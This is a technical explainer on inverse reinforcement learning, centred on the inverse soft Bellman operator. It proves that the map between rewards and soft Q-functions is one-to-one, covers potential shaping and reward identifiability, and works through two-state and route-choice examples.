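# The inverse soft Bellman operator: replacing rewards with soft Q-functions in inverse reinforcement learning

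## What are a reward, a soft Q-function and inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the observer knows the behaviour but not the reward. Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of this problem in 1964 as inverse optimal control. Ng and Russell brought it into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where the task is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The approach suits tasks such as walking or driving, which people perform easily but would struggle to write a reward for, as Gleave and Toyer point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy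 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

The inverse soft Bellman operator is a formula that takes a soft Q-function, which scores the long-run consequences of each action, and returns the corresponding reward. It is appealing because it can save computation. The usual inverse reinforcement learning methods guess a reward, solve a reinforcement learning problem to find the behaviour that reward implies, and repeat the process with a better guess.

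### Markov decision processes and occupancy measures

The Markov decision process is the standard model of sequential choice. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution p0 over starting states, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) for the next state s' after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Here, S and A are finite. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

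*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies inverse reinforcement learning to choosing a route by car, with road segments as states and turns as actions. The reward represents how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Nobody observes this weighting directly, so the data are the trips travellers take. The model has no discounting or chance events, but the general definition allows both. An example of a chance event is a driver heading for a bridge and finding it closed.

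Much of the mathematics becomes simpler with a count of where a policy goes in place of the policy itself. The occupancy measure of π is

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s | π), with t running from 0 upward.

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries of ρ sum to 1, so ρ is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. If the journey ended with probability 1 − γ after every action, ρ would be the distribution of the last state-action pair. With γ = 0.9, the first step has weight 0.1, the second 0.09 and the third 0.081. The average reward under ρ, E_ρ[r], equals 1 − γ times the expected discounted total reward.

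Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, leave out the factor 1 − γ, which rescales rewards and entropies alike. They use two standard facts about occupancy measures. A non-negative function ρ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it balances flow at every state, which in the normalized form reads

Σₐ ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) p0(s) + γ Σ P(s|s',a') ρ(s',a'), with the last sum over all s' and a'.

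The left side is the weight on state s, and the right side is the weight that arrives there from the start or from a previous state. These conditions are linear in ρ. ρ also determines its policy, because dividing ρ(s,a) by the total weight on s gives π(a|s) at every state the policy reaches. An optimization over policies can therefore become an optimization over a convex set of distributions.

### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

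An agent that simply maximizes expected reward can always do so with a deterministic policy. Real demonstrators aren't like that. The same commuter takes the ring road on Monday and the back streets on Tuesday, and sometimes misses a turn. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning accommodates this by paying the agent for randomness. The objective is to maximize

E_ρ[r(s,a)] + H(π), where H(π) = E_ρ[−log π(a|s)].

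H(π) is the discounted causal entropy. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced the causal version to inverse problems. "Causal" means that each action's uncertainty depends only on what the agent has seen so far. For example, the driver picks the bridge before learning whether it is open. An entropy taken over whole trajectories would also count the randomness of the environment, and Gleave and Toyer show that this pushes the agent towards actions with uncertain, possibly risky, outcomes. They also explain that the main reason for the entropy bonus is to let the model treat a demonstrator's lapses as random mistakes, so that no recorded trip has probability zero.

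The entropy bonus also rules out the trivial solution of zero reward everywhere, unless the expert chooses actions uniformly at random. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no such bonus, zero reward makes every policy optimal and therefore fits any expert.

The soft Q-function of a policy, Q(s,a), is the expected discounted reward after taking a in s, plus the entropy of the policy at all later states. The entropy of the present choice isn't in it. That part enters the soft value,

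V(s) = E[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)], with a drawn from π,

and the two are linked by Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, include a temperature that multiplies the entropy. Dividing rewards by the temperature has the same effect on the policy, so setting it to 1 loses nothing. As the temperature goes to zero the ordinary theory comes back.

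Which policy makes V(s) largest, for given numbers Q(s,a)? Let π_Q(a|s) be the softmax policy, proportional to exp Q(s,a). Its logarithm is Q(s,a) − log Σ exp Q(s,·), where the sum runs over actions. Solving that for Q and substituting into the definition of V gives an identity that Haarnoja and colleagues use in their proofs:

E_π[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)] = log Σ exp Q(s,·) − KL(π ‖ π_Q).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. So the best attainable value is log Σ exp Q(s,·), known as log-sum-exp, and only the softmax policy attains it. Log-sum-exp is the convex conjugate of negative entropy, as *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) states for any temperature.

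Suppose the ring road has Q = 1 and the back streets have Q = 0. Always taking the ring road is worth 1, and choosing by coin toss is worth 0.5 plus log 2, about 1.19. The softmax policy takes the ring road 73% of the time and is worth log(e + 1), about 1.31. Log-sum-exp always lies between the largest Q-value and that value plus log |A|, so it is a smoothed maximum.

Economists derive the same rule from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that only the agent sees. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that with suitably scaled Gumbel-distributed shocks, the two models give the same Q and the same choice probabilities, so no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish them.

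Putting log-sum-exp in place of V gives the soft Bellman equation for the best policy:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[log Σ exp Q(s',·)].

Q appears on both sides, so it isn't obvious that a solution exists, or that there is only one. A solution is a fixed point of the soft Bellman operator, which takes any function Q and returns the right-hand side. If two functions differ by at most ε at every state and action, their corresponding exponentials differ by a factor between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The same is true of the sums, so the two log-sum-exps differ by at most ε. Averaging over next states can't increase this difference, and discounting reduces it to at most γε. The operator is therefore a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point. Applying the operator repeatedly from any starting guess converges to that point, with the error multiplied by at most γ each time.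 *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) states the result for finite states and actions.

The same holds when the policy stays fixed and V is its soft value. Subtracting one output from another cancels the reward and entropy terms and leaves γ times an average of the difference between the inputs. Every pair of a reward and a policy therefore has exactly one soft Q-function.

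The softmax of the fixed point is the best policy, called the soft-optimal policy. Haarnoja and colleagues show that replacing any policy with the softmax of its own soft Q-function never lowers soft Q at any state or action. If this step can't improve a policy, the policy is already the softmax of its own soft Q-function, which therefore solves the soft Bellman equation. Repeating the step is called soft policy iteration.

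### The inverse problem

Now remove r from the model and put in its place an expert, with policy π_E and occupancy measure ρ_E. Ho and Ermon set up the search for a reward as a contest, writing it in terms of costs, which are negative rewards. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, restate it with rewards:

max over r, min over π, of L(π,r) = E_ρE[r] − E_ρ[r] − H(π) − ψ(r).

E_ρE[r] is the average reward that the expert receives under the candidate r. The terms −E_ρ[r] − H(π) subtract the average reward of another policy π under the same r, plus its entropy. Minimizing over π selects the policy with the highest sum of reward and entropy, which is the soft-optimal policy for r. The penalty ψ(r) is a convex function that penalizes rewards the modeller considers implausible, and it may be infinite for rewards the modeller wants to exclude.

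L*(r) is the minimum of L over the rival's policies. If the rival copies the expert, the two reward terms cancel and L equals −H(π_E) − ψ(r), so L*(r) never exceeds this value. It equals this value exactly when the expert's policy is soft-optimal for r. Leaving ψ aside, maximizing over r therefore means finding rewards under which no policy does better than the expert's, and there are usually many such rewards.

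Why have ψ at all? The difficulty comes from finite data. With r free to be any function on states and actions, the slope of L* with respect to a single entry r(s,a), before the penalty, is

ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_r(s,a),

where ρ_r is the occupancy measure of the soft-optimal policy for r. Ziebart and colleagues derived the corresponding formula for rewards that are weighted sums of features, with demonstrated feature averages minus predicted ones. Suppose that fifty recorded trips pass a certain exit and none takes it. The estimate of ρ_E for that exit is zero, while a softmax policy gives every action some probability, so the slope is negative however low the reward already is. The fitted reward sinks without limit. Ho and Ermon describe the consequence for the policy: with a constant ψ the learner must match the expert's occupancy exactly, and in a large environment it would have to avoid every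 state-action pair that happens to be missing from the sample. A suitable ψ stops the slide, and its form also decides which statistical distance between ρ and ρ_E the learner ends up minimizing.

### The nested loop

The function L* is concave in r. For each fixed π, L is linear in r apart from the convex penalty, and a minimum of linear functions minus a convex function is concave. An algorithm that climbs L* therefore won't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one.

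Each step takes a lot of computation because the slope contains ρ_r, which belongs to the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Changing the reward on one road changes the values of all the roads leading to it, and with them the policy. The direct method therefore has an outer loop that adjusts the reward and an inner loop that solves for the policy again after each adjustment. The algorithm of Herman and colleagues works this way, running soft Q-iteration to convergence at every parameter update. Rust's 1987 nested fixed-point algorithm, which Kang describes, is the counterpart in economics.

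The contraction bound implies that cutting the initial error in Q by a factor of a million takes up to 132 sweeps through the state-action table when γ = 0.9, and up to 1,375 when γ = 0.99. For a problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions, 500 reward updates at the higher discount factor could require almost 7 billion table-entry updates, each involving an average over next states. Starting each inner run from the previous solution helps, as Herman and colleagues note. This calculation assumes that the transition probabilities are known. When they aren't, the inner loop is reinforcement learning by trial and error, which is far more demanding. The Google Maps road network has about 200 million states, and *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes the reinforcement learning problem inside each gradient step as a significant obstacle to scale.

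Recent work still starts from this structure. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sevriukov, Barabanova et al., 2026) treats the task as a bilevel problem and differentiates through the inner solution, which requires computing how the optimized policy changes with the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gathers demonstrations under several sets of transition rules, and each gradient step requires solving one reinforcement learning problem for every distinct set selected so far. With five sets, 100 gradient steps require solving 500 such problems in one round.

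*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes a variant that takes less computation, in which maximum-likelihood methods alternate one round of soft policy iteration with one reward step instead of solving the inner problem fully. This merges the two loops into one and converges under suitable conditions. It still has to maintain both a reward and a policy, and the policy is always somewhat short of optimal for the current reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, consider even the single loop a source of extra computation and instability. Their method has no loop between reward and policy, and in most of their settings it trained two to three times faster than the fastest alternative.

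Keeping the reward and the policy as separate objects also seems unnecessary because the soft-optimal Q gives the policy directly, as its softmax. The soft Bellman equation contains only Q, the reward and the transition probabilities, so Q might determine the reward as well. If it does, the search could run over Q alone, with no inner problem to solve.

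## How does a soft Q-function determine a reward, and why is the map one-to-one?

Moving one term of the soft Bellman equation to the other side gives a formula for the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')].

Q(s,a) is the expected soft return from the current action onwards, and γE[V(s')] is the part that comes from the next state onwards, so the reward for the current action is the difference, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')]. This formula depends on which policy's soft value V is. It can be the value of a fixed policy or of the softmax policy defined by Q. These choices give two different operators, and each needs its own proof that it is one-to-one.

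### The fixed-policy operator and the optimal operator

Take any policy π, whether or not it has anything to do with Q, and let V^π be its soft value. Garg and colleagues define the inverse soft Bellman operator for π as

(T^πQ)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s')].

The result is the reward for which Q is the soft Q-function of π, though π may be a poor policy for that reward.

The optimal inverse operator needs no separate policy:

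(T*Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[log Σ exp Q(s',·)].

The inverse soft Bellman operator maps Q to the reward for which Q solves the soft Bellman equation. Under that reward, Q is the soft Q-function of the optimal policy, which is the softmax π_Q.

The previous section showed that V^π(s) equals log Σ exp Q(s,·) minus the KL divergence from π to π_Q at s. Substituting this into T^π gives

T^πQ = T*Q + γE[KL(π ‖ π_Q) at s'].

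The divergence is zero when π = π_Q, so T*Q = T^πQ for that policy. For any other policy, T^πQ is at least as large as T*Q at every state and action, because a policy that chooses worse than the softmax can have the same Q only if the rewards are higher.

A small example makes the difference concrete. There are two states, A and B, with γ = 0.5 and no chance events. In either state, "stay" keeps the agent where it is and "move" takes it to the other state. Let Q(A,stay) = ln 3 ≈ 1.099 and let the other three entries be 0. The soft values are V(A) = ln(3 + 1) ≈ 1.386 and V(B) = ln(1 + 1) ≈ 0.693. Subtracting half the value of the next state gives T*Q:

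- r(A,stay) = 1.099 − 0.693 = 0.405
- r(A,move) = 0 − 0.347 = −0.347
- r(B,stay) = 0 − 0.347 = −0.347
- r(B,move) = 0 − 0.693 = −0.693

The softmax policy stays at A with probability 3/4 and chooses each action at B with probability 1/2. If we keep the same Q but let π choose each action with probability 1/2 in both states, V^π(A) falls to 1.242 and V^π(B) doesn't change. The rewards for the two actions that lead to A rise by 0.072, to 0.477 and −0.621, and the other two rewards don't change. The same Q-values therefore give different rewards under the two operators.

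T* and T^π are easy to confuse because they agree when π = π_Q. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) prove a one-to-one correspondence for language models, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Their appendix states the result "for a fixed policy", but the proof is about optimal Q-functions, whose policy changes with the reward. T* agrees with a different T^π at each Q, so showing that every T^π is one-to-one doesn't prove that T* is. Similarly, |x| equals x on one side of zero and −x on the other, and both of those functions are one-to-one, but |x| sends 2 and −2 to the same number.

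### Inverting the fixed-policy operator

For a fixed policy, the proof is linear algebra. Write Q and r as vectors with one entry per state-action pair. Let P^π be the matrix that averages a vector over the next state and the next action:

(P^πx)(s,a) = E[x(s',a')], with s' drawn from P(·|s,a) and a' from π(·|s').

The expected soft value of the next state is then P^π(Q − log π), and the operator becomes

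r = Q − γP^π(Q − log π) = (I − γP^π)Q + γP^π log π.

The last term doesn't contain Q, so T^π is a linear map plus a constant vector. It is one-to-one and reaches every reward if and only if the matrix I − γP^π is invertible.

Suppose that (I − γP^π)x = 0 for some vector x, so x = γP^πx. Each entry of P^πx is an average of entries of x, so it can't be larger in size than the largest entry of x. The largest entry of x is therefore at most γ times itself, which for γ < 1 forces x to be zero. A square matrix that sends only the zero vector to zero has an inverse, so every reward has exactly one Q:

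Q = (I − γP^π)⁻¹(r − γP^π log π).

Garg and colleagues write the same solution as (I − γP^π)⁻¹(r − log π) + log π. The two forms agree when π gives every action a positive probability. If π never takes some action, log π is minus infinity there and their form is undefined, while P^π log π remains finite under the usual convention that 0 · log 0 = 0.

The inverse can be expanded as a Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series:

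(I − γP^π)⁻¹ = I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …

Multiplying the first k + 1 terms by I − γP^π leaves I − γᵏ⁺¹(P^π)ᵏ⁺¹, and the second part vanishes as k grows. Applying the series to r − γP^π log π gives

Q = r + γP^π(r − log π) + γ²(P^π)²(r − log π) + …

The matrix (P^π)ᵏ averages over where the agent will be k steps later. The formula therefore adds the present reward to the discounted reward and entropy at every later step. This matches the earlier definition of the soft Q-function.

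*Inverse Preference Learning* (2023), which learns from preference comparisons, drops the entropy and uses the simpler relation r = (I − γP^π)Q. Its algorithm alternates between fitting Q to the preferences and updating the policy. Each update changes P^π, so successive Q-functions can differ while representing the same reward. The same happens in the two-state example if the four rewards of T*Q stay fixed but the agent chooses between its actions with equal probability in each state. Solving for V^π(A) and V^π(B) then gives Q-values of 0.991, −0.036, −0.036 and −0.108. Each is lower than the corresponding value under the softmax policy, because no policy can improve on soft-optimal values.

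The proof also extends to infinitely many states if the Q-functions are bounded. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) applies it to language generation, where the states are token sequences of every length and the model can also take a backspace action. An infinite matrix that sends only zero to zero may still lack an inverse, so the proof has to use the Neumann series, which converges for bounded functions. Uniqueness can fail for unbounded ones. For example, suppose a text grows by one token at every step and γ = 0.5. Adding 2ⁿ to every Q-value of a text of length n then changes each reward by 2ⁿ − 0.5 · 2ⁿ⁺¹ = 0. Kang allows continuous states and avoids this problem by working only with bounded functions.

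### Inverting the optimal operator

T* contains a log-sum-exp, so no single matrix can invert it. The proof by Garg and colleagues instead moves one term of T*Q = r to the other side, which gives the soft Bellman equation for the reward r. As the previous section showed, this equation has exactly one solution Q for every reward, because the soft Bellman operator is a contraction. T* therefore maps exactly one Q to each reward, so it is a bijection.

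The only property of the log-sum-exp that this argument uses is the contraction. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) applies the same reasoning with an ordinary maximum to construct rewards for which a chosen Q-function is optimal.

Since T* accepts any table of numbers, every table of numbers is the optimal soft Q-function of some reward. A given reward constrains the values in its Q-function, but when the reward is free, we can choose one to fit any table. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always an optimal soft Q-function for some reward. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and samples from the softmax of those scores, so the logits can serve as Q. Rafailov and colleagues add that the corresponding reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. The bijection guarantees that a reward exists, but not that anyone would recognize it as a goal.

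The map is one-to-one only for rewards that depend on just the state and the action. If the reward also depends on the next state, Q determines only its average over next states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves this for the Q-function of a fixed policy, the ordinary optimal Q-function and the soft one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives it again and extends it to every policy computed from one of these Q-functions. For example, if a driver finds a bridge closed one time in ten, a reward of −1 on every attempt has the same average as a reward of −10 only when the bridge is closed, so both rewards produce the same Q and the same behaviour.

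### Recovering Q in the two-state example

Soft value iteration recovers Q from the reward by applying the soft Bellman operator repeatedly. The iteration in the table starts from zero and uses the four rewards computed with T* above.

| Round | Q(A,stay) | Q(A,move) | Q(B,stay) | Q(B,move) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.099 |
| 1 | 0.752 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.347 | 0.347 |
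| 2 | 0.975 | −0.079 | −0.079 | −0.124 | 0.124 |
| 3 | 1.042 | −0.051 | −0.051 | −0.056 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 1.071 | −0.027 | −0.027 | −0.027 | 0.027 |
| Exact | 1.099 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first round, both states have value ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so every reward goes up by half of that, 0.347. The second round uses the new values V(A) = 1.138 and V(B) = 0.535, and so on. The contraction bound guarantees that the largest error at least halves each round. By the tenth round, every entry is within 0.001 of the original Q.

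The errors also become almost equal. After four rounds, all four entries are too low by about 0.027. An equal error in every entry doesn't change a softmax, so the policy converges sooner than the values do. The probability of staying at A is already 0.7499 in round 4, compared with an exact value of 0.75.

### Cost and accuracy in each direction

Computing r from Q with T* takes one pass through the table, with one log-sum-exp per state and one subtraction per state-action pair. Recovering Q from r is a planning problem, and in the earlier illustration with γ = 0.99, soft value iteration could need 1,375 passes to solve it. If the policy is fixed, recovering Q only requires solving a linear system with one unknown value per state, which is easier than planning but still far more work than a subtraction.

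Recovering r from Q is easier than computing Q from r, and the difference grows when the transition probabilities are unknown. The reward can't be computed exactly in that case, because its formula contains an average over next states. But one observed transition from s to s' gives Q(s,a) − γV(s'), and Garg and colleagues point out that the average of this quantity over next states is r(s,a). A single transition doesn't give a similar estimate of Q from r, because Q depends on everything that can happen later.

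In a language model, the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token, so the subtraction is exact. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a method that uses this fact to compute a reward for each token. The method treats the logits of a trained language model as the soft Q-function and applies the inverse soft Bellman operator to them. Its justification depends on the assumption that the training text comes from near-optimal experts. Without that assumption, the subtraction still works, but the resulting reward may not be useful.

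The two directions also treat errors differently. Write ‖x‖ for the largest absolute entry of x. The bound on log-sum-exps behind the contraction proof gives, for any two Q-functions,

(1 − γ)‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ ≤ ‖T*Q₁ − T*Q₂‖ ≤ (1 + γ)‖Q₁ − Q₂‖.

The same bounds hold for T^π. The left inequality alone shows that two different Q-functions can't share a reward. It also shows that planning can magnify an error in the reward by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, adding 0.01 to every reward adds 1 to every Q-value.

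A Q-function that is accurate enough to act on can still give a poor reward, because rewards are usually much smaller than Q-values. The right inequality means that the subtraction at most doubles an error in Q. If rewards are around 1 and γ = 0.99, Q-values are around 100, and a 1% error in Q is an error of about 1. The computed reward could then be wrong by almost 2, when the true reward is only around 1.

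### Discounting and termination

Computing the reward from Q by subtraction works for any γ, including 1. Only recovering Q from the reward uses γ < 1, and the reason is the same for both operators. Herman and colleagues prove the contraction as follows. Suppose Q₁ exceeds Q₂ by at most d everywhere. Raising entries of Q never lowers the output of the soft Bellman operator, so the output for Q₁ is at most the output for Q₂ + d. Adding d to every Q-value adds d to every log-sum-exp, which becomes γd after discounting. The output for Q₁ therefore exceeds the output for Q₂ by at most γd. With γ = 1, this argument does not show that the gap shrinks.

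Without discounting, the map really does stop being one-to-one if the process runs forever. Adding a constant c to Q adds c to the value of every state, and the two cancel:

(Q + c) − E[V(s') + c] = Q − E[V(s')].

With γ = 1, the map is not one-to-one. In the two-state example, the rewards are then −0.288, −0.693, −0.693 and −1.386, and adding 10 to every Q-value leaves them unchanged. For a fixed policy, the matrix I − P^π sends every constant vector to zero, so it has no inverse. In the table above, the errors were almost equal to one another by round 4, and from then on only the discount factor shrank them, so with γ = 1 a constant error would never go away.

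When γ = 1, some rewards also have no soft Q-function. The definitions of T* and π_Q then give r(s,a) − log π_Q(a|s) = V(s) − E[V(s')]. Over a long trajectory, the right-hand side adds up to V at the first state minus the expected V at the last. This total stays bounded, so the long-run average of reward plus entropy under π_Q is zero. A reward therefore has no Q if the best attainable average of reward plus entropy isn't zero.

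The theory of average-reward problems repairs this by adding that best average to the equation as a further unknown, g:

Q(s,a) + g = r(s,a) + E[V(s')].

*Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) replaces entropy with a general class of regularizers and proves that, under conditions on how the process moves between states, g is unique and Q is unique up to an additive constant. In the two-state example, where the agent can get from either state to the other, only this constant is left undetermined.

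A stronger condition removes even the constant. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which studies games among very many small players, assumes that the next-state probabilities never fall below some fixed positive measure, whatever the current state and action. Subtracting this common part leaves weights that sum to less than 1, and their sum acts as a discount factor. The soft Bellman operator is then a strict contraction again, so each reward has exactly one Q. The two-state example doesn't meet the condition, because staying at A and staying at B have no next state in common.

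Setting γ = 1 is often harmless in the many problems that end. *Global path preference and local response* (2023) explains that route-choice modellers often do this because every trip stops at a known destination. The value there is fixed, usually at zero. An action that ends the trip then has r = Q − 0, so a constant added to Q no longer cancels and changes that action's reward.

Rafailov and colleagues use a fixed final value to prove the correspondence for language models without discounting. If two different rewards had the same optimal Q-function, there would be a last place in the text where the rewards differ. All later rewards agree, so the value of the next state is the same under both. The two Q-values at that place would then have to differ, which contradicts the assumption. In the other direction, subtracting the next state's value from any Q gives a reward. The proof relies on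 a growing text never returning to an earlier state. *ShiQ* (2025) likewise obtains a unique solution for language models with γ = 1, where the text has a finite horizon and each state records how far along the text is.

This backward argument doesn't apply to road networks, because they have loops. The map is still one-to-one as long as the destination can be reached from every state. Suppose Q₁ and Q₂ give the same reward, and take the entry where Q₁ exceeds Q₂ by the most. The excess there is the average excess in value over the next states, so it must be equally large for every action in each of those states. The same holds for the states after them, and so on to the destination. The excess is zero at the destination, so it must be zero everywhere.

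Loops can prevent Q from existing. With deterministic moves and γ = 1, setting z(s) = exp V(s) turns the soft Bellman equation into a linear system, z = Mz + b. *Arc travel time and path choice model estimation subsumed* (2022) describes this form, in which M holds the exponentials of the rewards on each link and b marks the destination. The value z(s) is the sum of exp(total reward) over every path from s to the destination. With loops there are infinitely many paths, so the sum can diverge.

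A driver at a single junction can circle the block, with reward r₁, or finish the trip, with reward r₂. The sum of exp(total reward) over all routes is exp(r₂) · (1 + exp(r₁) + exp(2r₁) + …), which is finite only when r₁ is negative. With r₁ = −ln 2 and r₂ = 0, the sum is 2, both Q-values are 0, and the driver chooses each option with probability 1/2 every time. With r₁ = 0, circling has no penalty and each further choice earns an entropy bonus, so the value of the junction is infinite and no Q exists. T* also gives only negative values of r₁ here, because r₁ = log π_Q(circle) is negative whatever the Q-values are.

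## What does the one-to-one map leave undetermined?

Behaviour does not determine the reward, even though the map between rewards and soft Q-functions is one-to-one. An observer who knew Q could recover the reward, but actions reveal at best the softmax policy, and many Q-functions have the same softmax.

### One free number per state

A reward and Q each have |S||A| entries. A policy has only |S|(|A| − 1) independent entries, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. Behaviour therefore leaves |S| numbers undetermined, one per state. The two-state example has four rewards, two independent choice probabilities and two undetermined numbers. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, knowing the policy exactly provides 9,000 numbers and leaves 1,000 undetermined.

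The free number is the overall level of Q in each state. Since log π_Q(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the policy determines the difference between the Q-values of two actions in the same state, but not their common level. Adding c(s) to every Q-value in state s multiplies every exponential there by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The soft value V(s) also rises by c(s), so the reward becomes

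T*(Q + c) = T*Q + c(s) − γE[c(s')].

This change to the reward is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced for ordinary reinforcement learning in 1999. It adds an amount to Q that depends on the state but not the action.

Potential shaping is the only change to the reward that preserves the policy. Suppose r₁ and r₂ have the same soft-optimal policy π. Then Q₁ − V₁ and Q₂ − V₂ both equal log π, so Q₁ − Q₂ = V₁ − V₂ = c(s), which depends only on the state. Applying T* to both Q-functions shows that r₁ and r₂ differ by potential shaping. Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002), and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) give it for entropy-regularized problems in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

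Different choices of c also give different rewards, because they give different Q-functions and T* is one-to-one. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the same fact in terms of values. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v(s), exactly one reward makes that policy soft-optimal with soft value v:

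r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

Setting v to zero gives the simplest choice, r = log π. This reward doesn't depend on the discount factor γ or the transition probabilities, so it explains the behaviour equally well for any γ. An observer watching an agent in one environment therefore can't determine γ either, and has to assume it or learn it elsewhere.

The count of one free number per state also requires the observer to know the policy in every state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that even unlimited trajectories do not constrain the rewards in unreachable states.

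### Shaping in the two-state example

Let c(A) = 1 and c(B) = 0. The Q-values at A rise to 2.099 and 1, and those at B stay at 0. The rewards become:

- r(A,stay) = 0.405 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.905
- r(A,move) = −0.347 + 1 = 0.653
- r(B,stay) = −0.347
- r(B,move) = −0.693 − 0.5 = −1.193

The agent still stays at A with probability 3/4 and chooses each action at B with probability 1/2. With c(A) = 2, moving away from A has a higher immediate reward than staying, 1.653 against 1.405, but the agent still prefers to stay because returning from B now has a reward of −1.693. The agent's behaviour is enough to infer which action is better in the long run, but not which has the higher immediate reward.

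Shaping adds c(s) − γc(s') to the reward for each transition from s to s'. The next transition adds c(s'), which after discounting cancels the −γc(s'). Only the c of the starting state remains, so the total reward of every policy from that state rises by the same amount. In the example, an agent that starts at A collects 0.811 if it always stays and −0.924 if it always moves. Shaping with c(A) = 1 raises these totals to 1.811 and 0.076, and the difference between them is still 1.735.

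So the missing levels don't matter for comparing policies in the original environment. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) use this in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, where they put log π in place of the unknown reward to estimate how much one policy gains over another. Their method also covers an agent that adapts after losing some of its options, for example when a platform withdraws a product. It works only if the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same.

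### When the transition probabilities change

The term γE[c(s')] depends on the transition probabilities, so two rewards that are equivalent in one environment may not be equivalent in another. Suppose the road from A to B closes, so that "move" at A now leaves the agent at A. Both actions at A then lead to the same state, and the choice between them depends only on their immediate rewards. The table compares four rewards that explain the original behaviour equally well.

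| Reward | r(A,stay) | r(A,move) | r(B,stay) | r(B,move) | Chance of "stay" at A after the closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.405 | −0.347 | −0.347 | −0.693 | 68% |
| c(A) = 1, c(B) = 0 | 0.905 | 0.653 | −0.347 | −1.193 | 56% |
| c(A) = 2, c(B) = 0 | 1.405 | 1.653 | −0.347 | −1.693 | 44% |
| log π | −0.288 | −1.386 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 75% |

No amount of data from before the closure can show which row is right.

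The inverse operator also depends on the transition probabilities. Applying T* to the original Q after the closure changes r(A,move) from −0.347 to −0.693, because the action now leads to the more valuable state. A stored Q-function therefore represents a reward only together with the environment it came from. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their recovered rewards depend on the dynamics, which prevents straightforward transfer.

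*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* presents this as a reason to learn an explicit reward function instead of Q, which mixes reward with dynamics. Learning the reward explicitly has a practical advantage, because recovering it later doesn't require the old transition probabilities. But it doesn't remove the ambiguity, because every reward in the table is an explicit function of state and action, and they all fit demonstrations from one environment equally well.

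Demonstrations from a second environment can help determine the reward. After the closure, the log-odds of staying at A are 0.752 − 0.5(c(A) − c(B)). If the agent stays 68% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.752, so an observer can conclude that c(A) = c(B). Only a constant then remains undetermined. Adding k to every c(s) adds (1 − γ)k to every reward, which affects no choice in either environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, determine the reward up to such a constant.

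According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments are not sufficiently different to determine the reward if shaping it with one potential in the first and another in the second produces the same new reward. Demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, so *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets the learner choose which environments to query, and gives guarantees on how many samples it needs.

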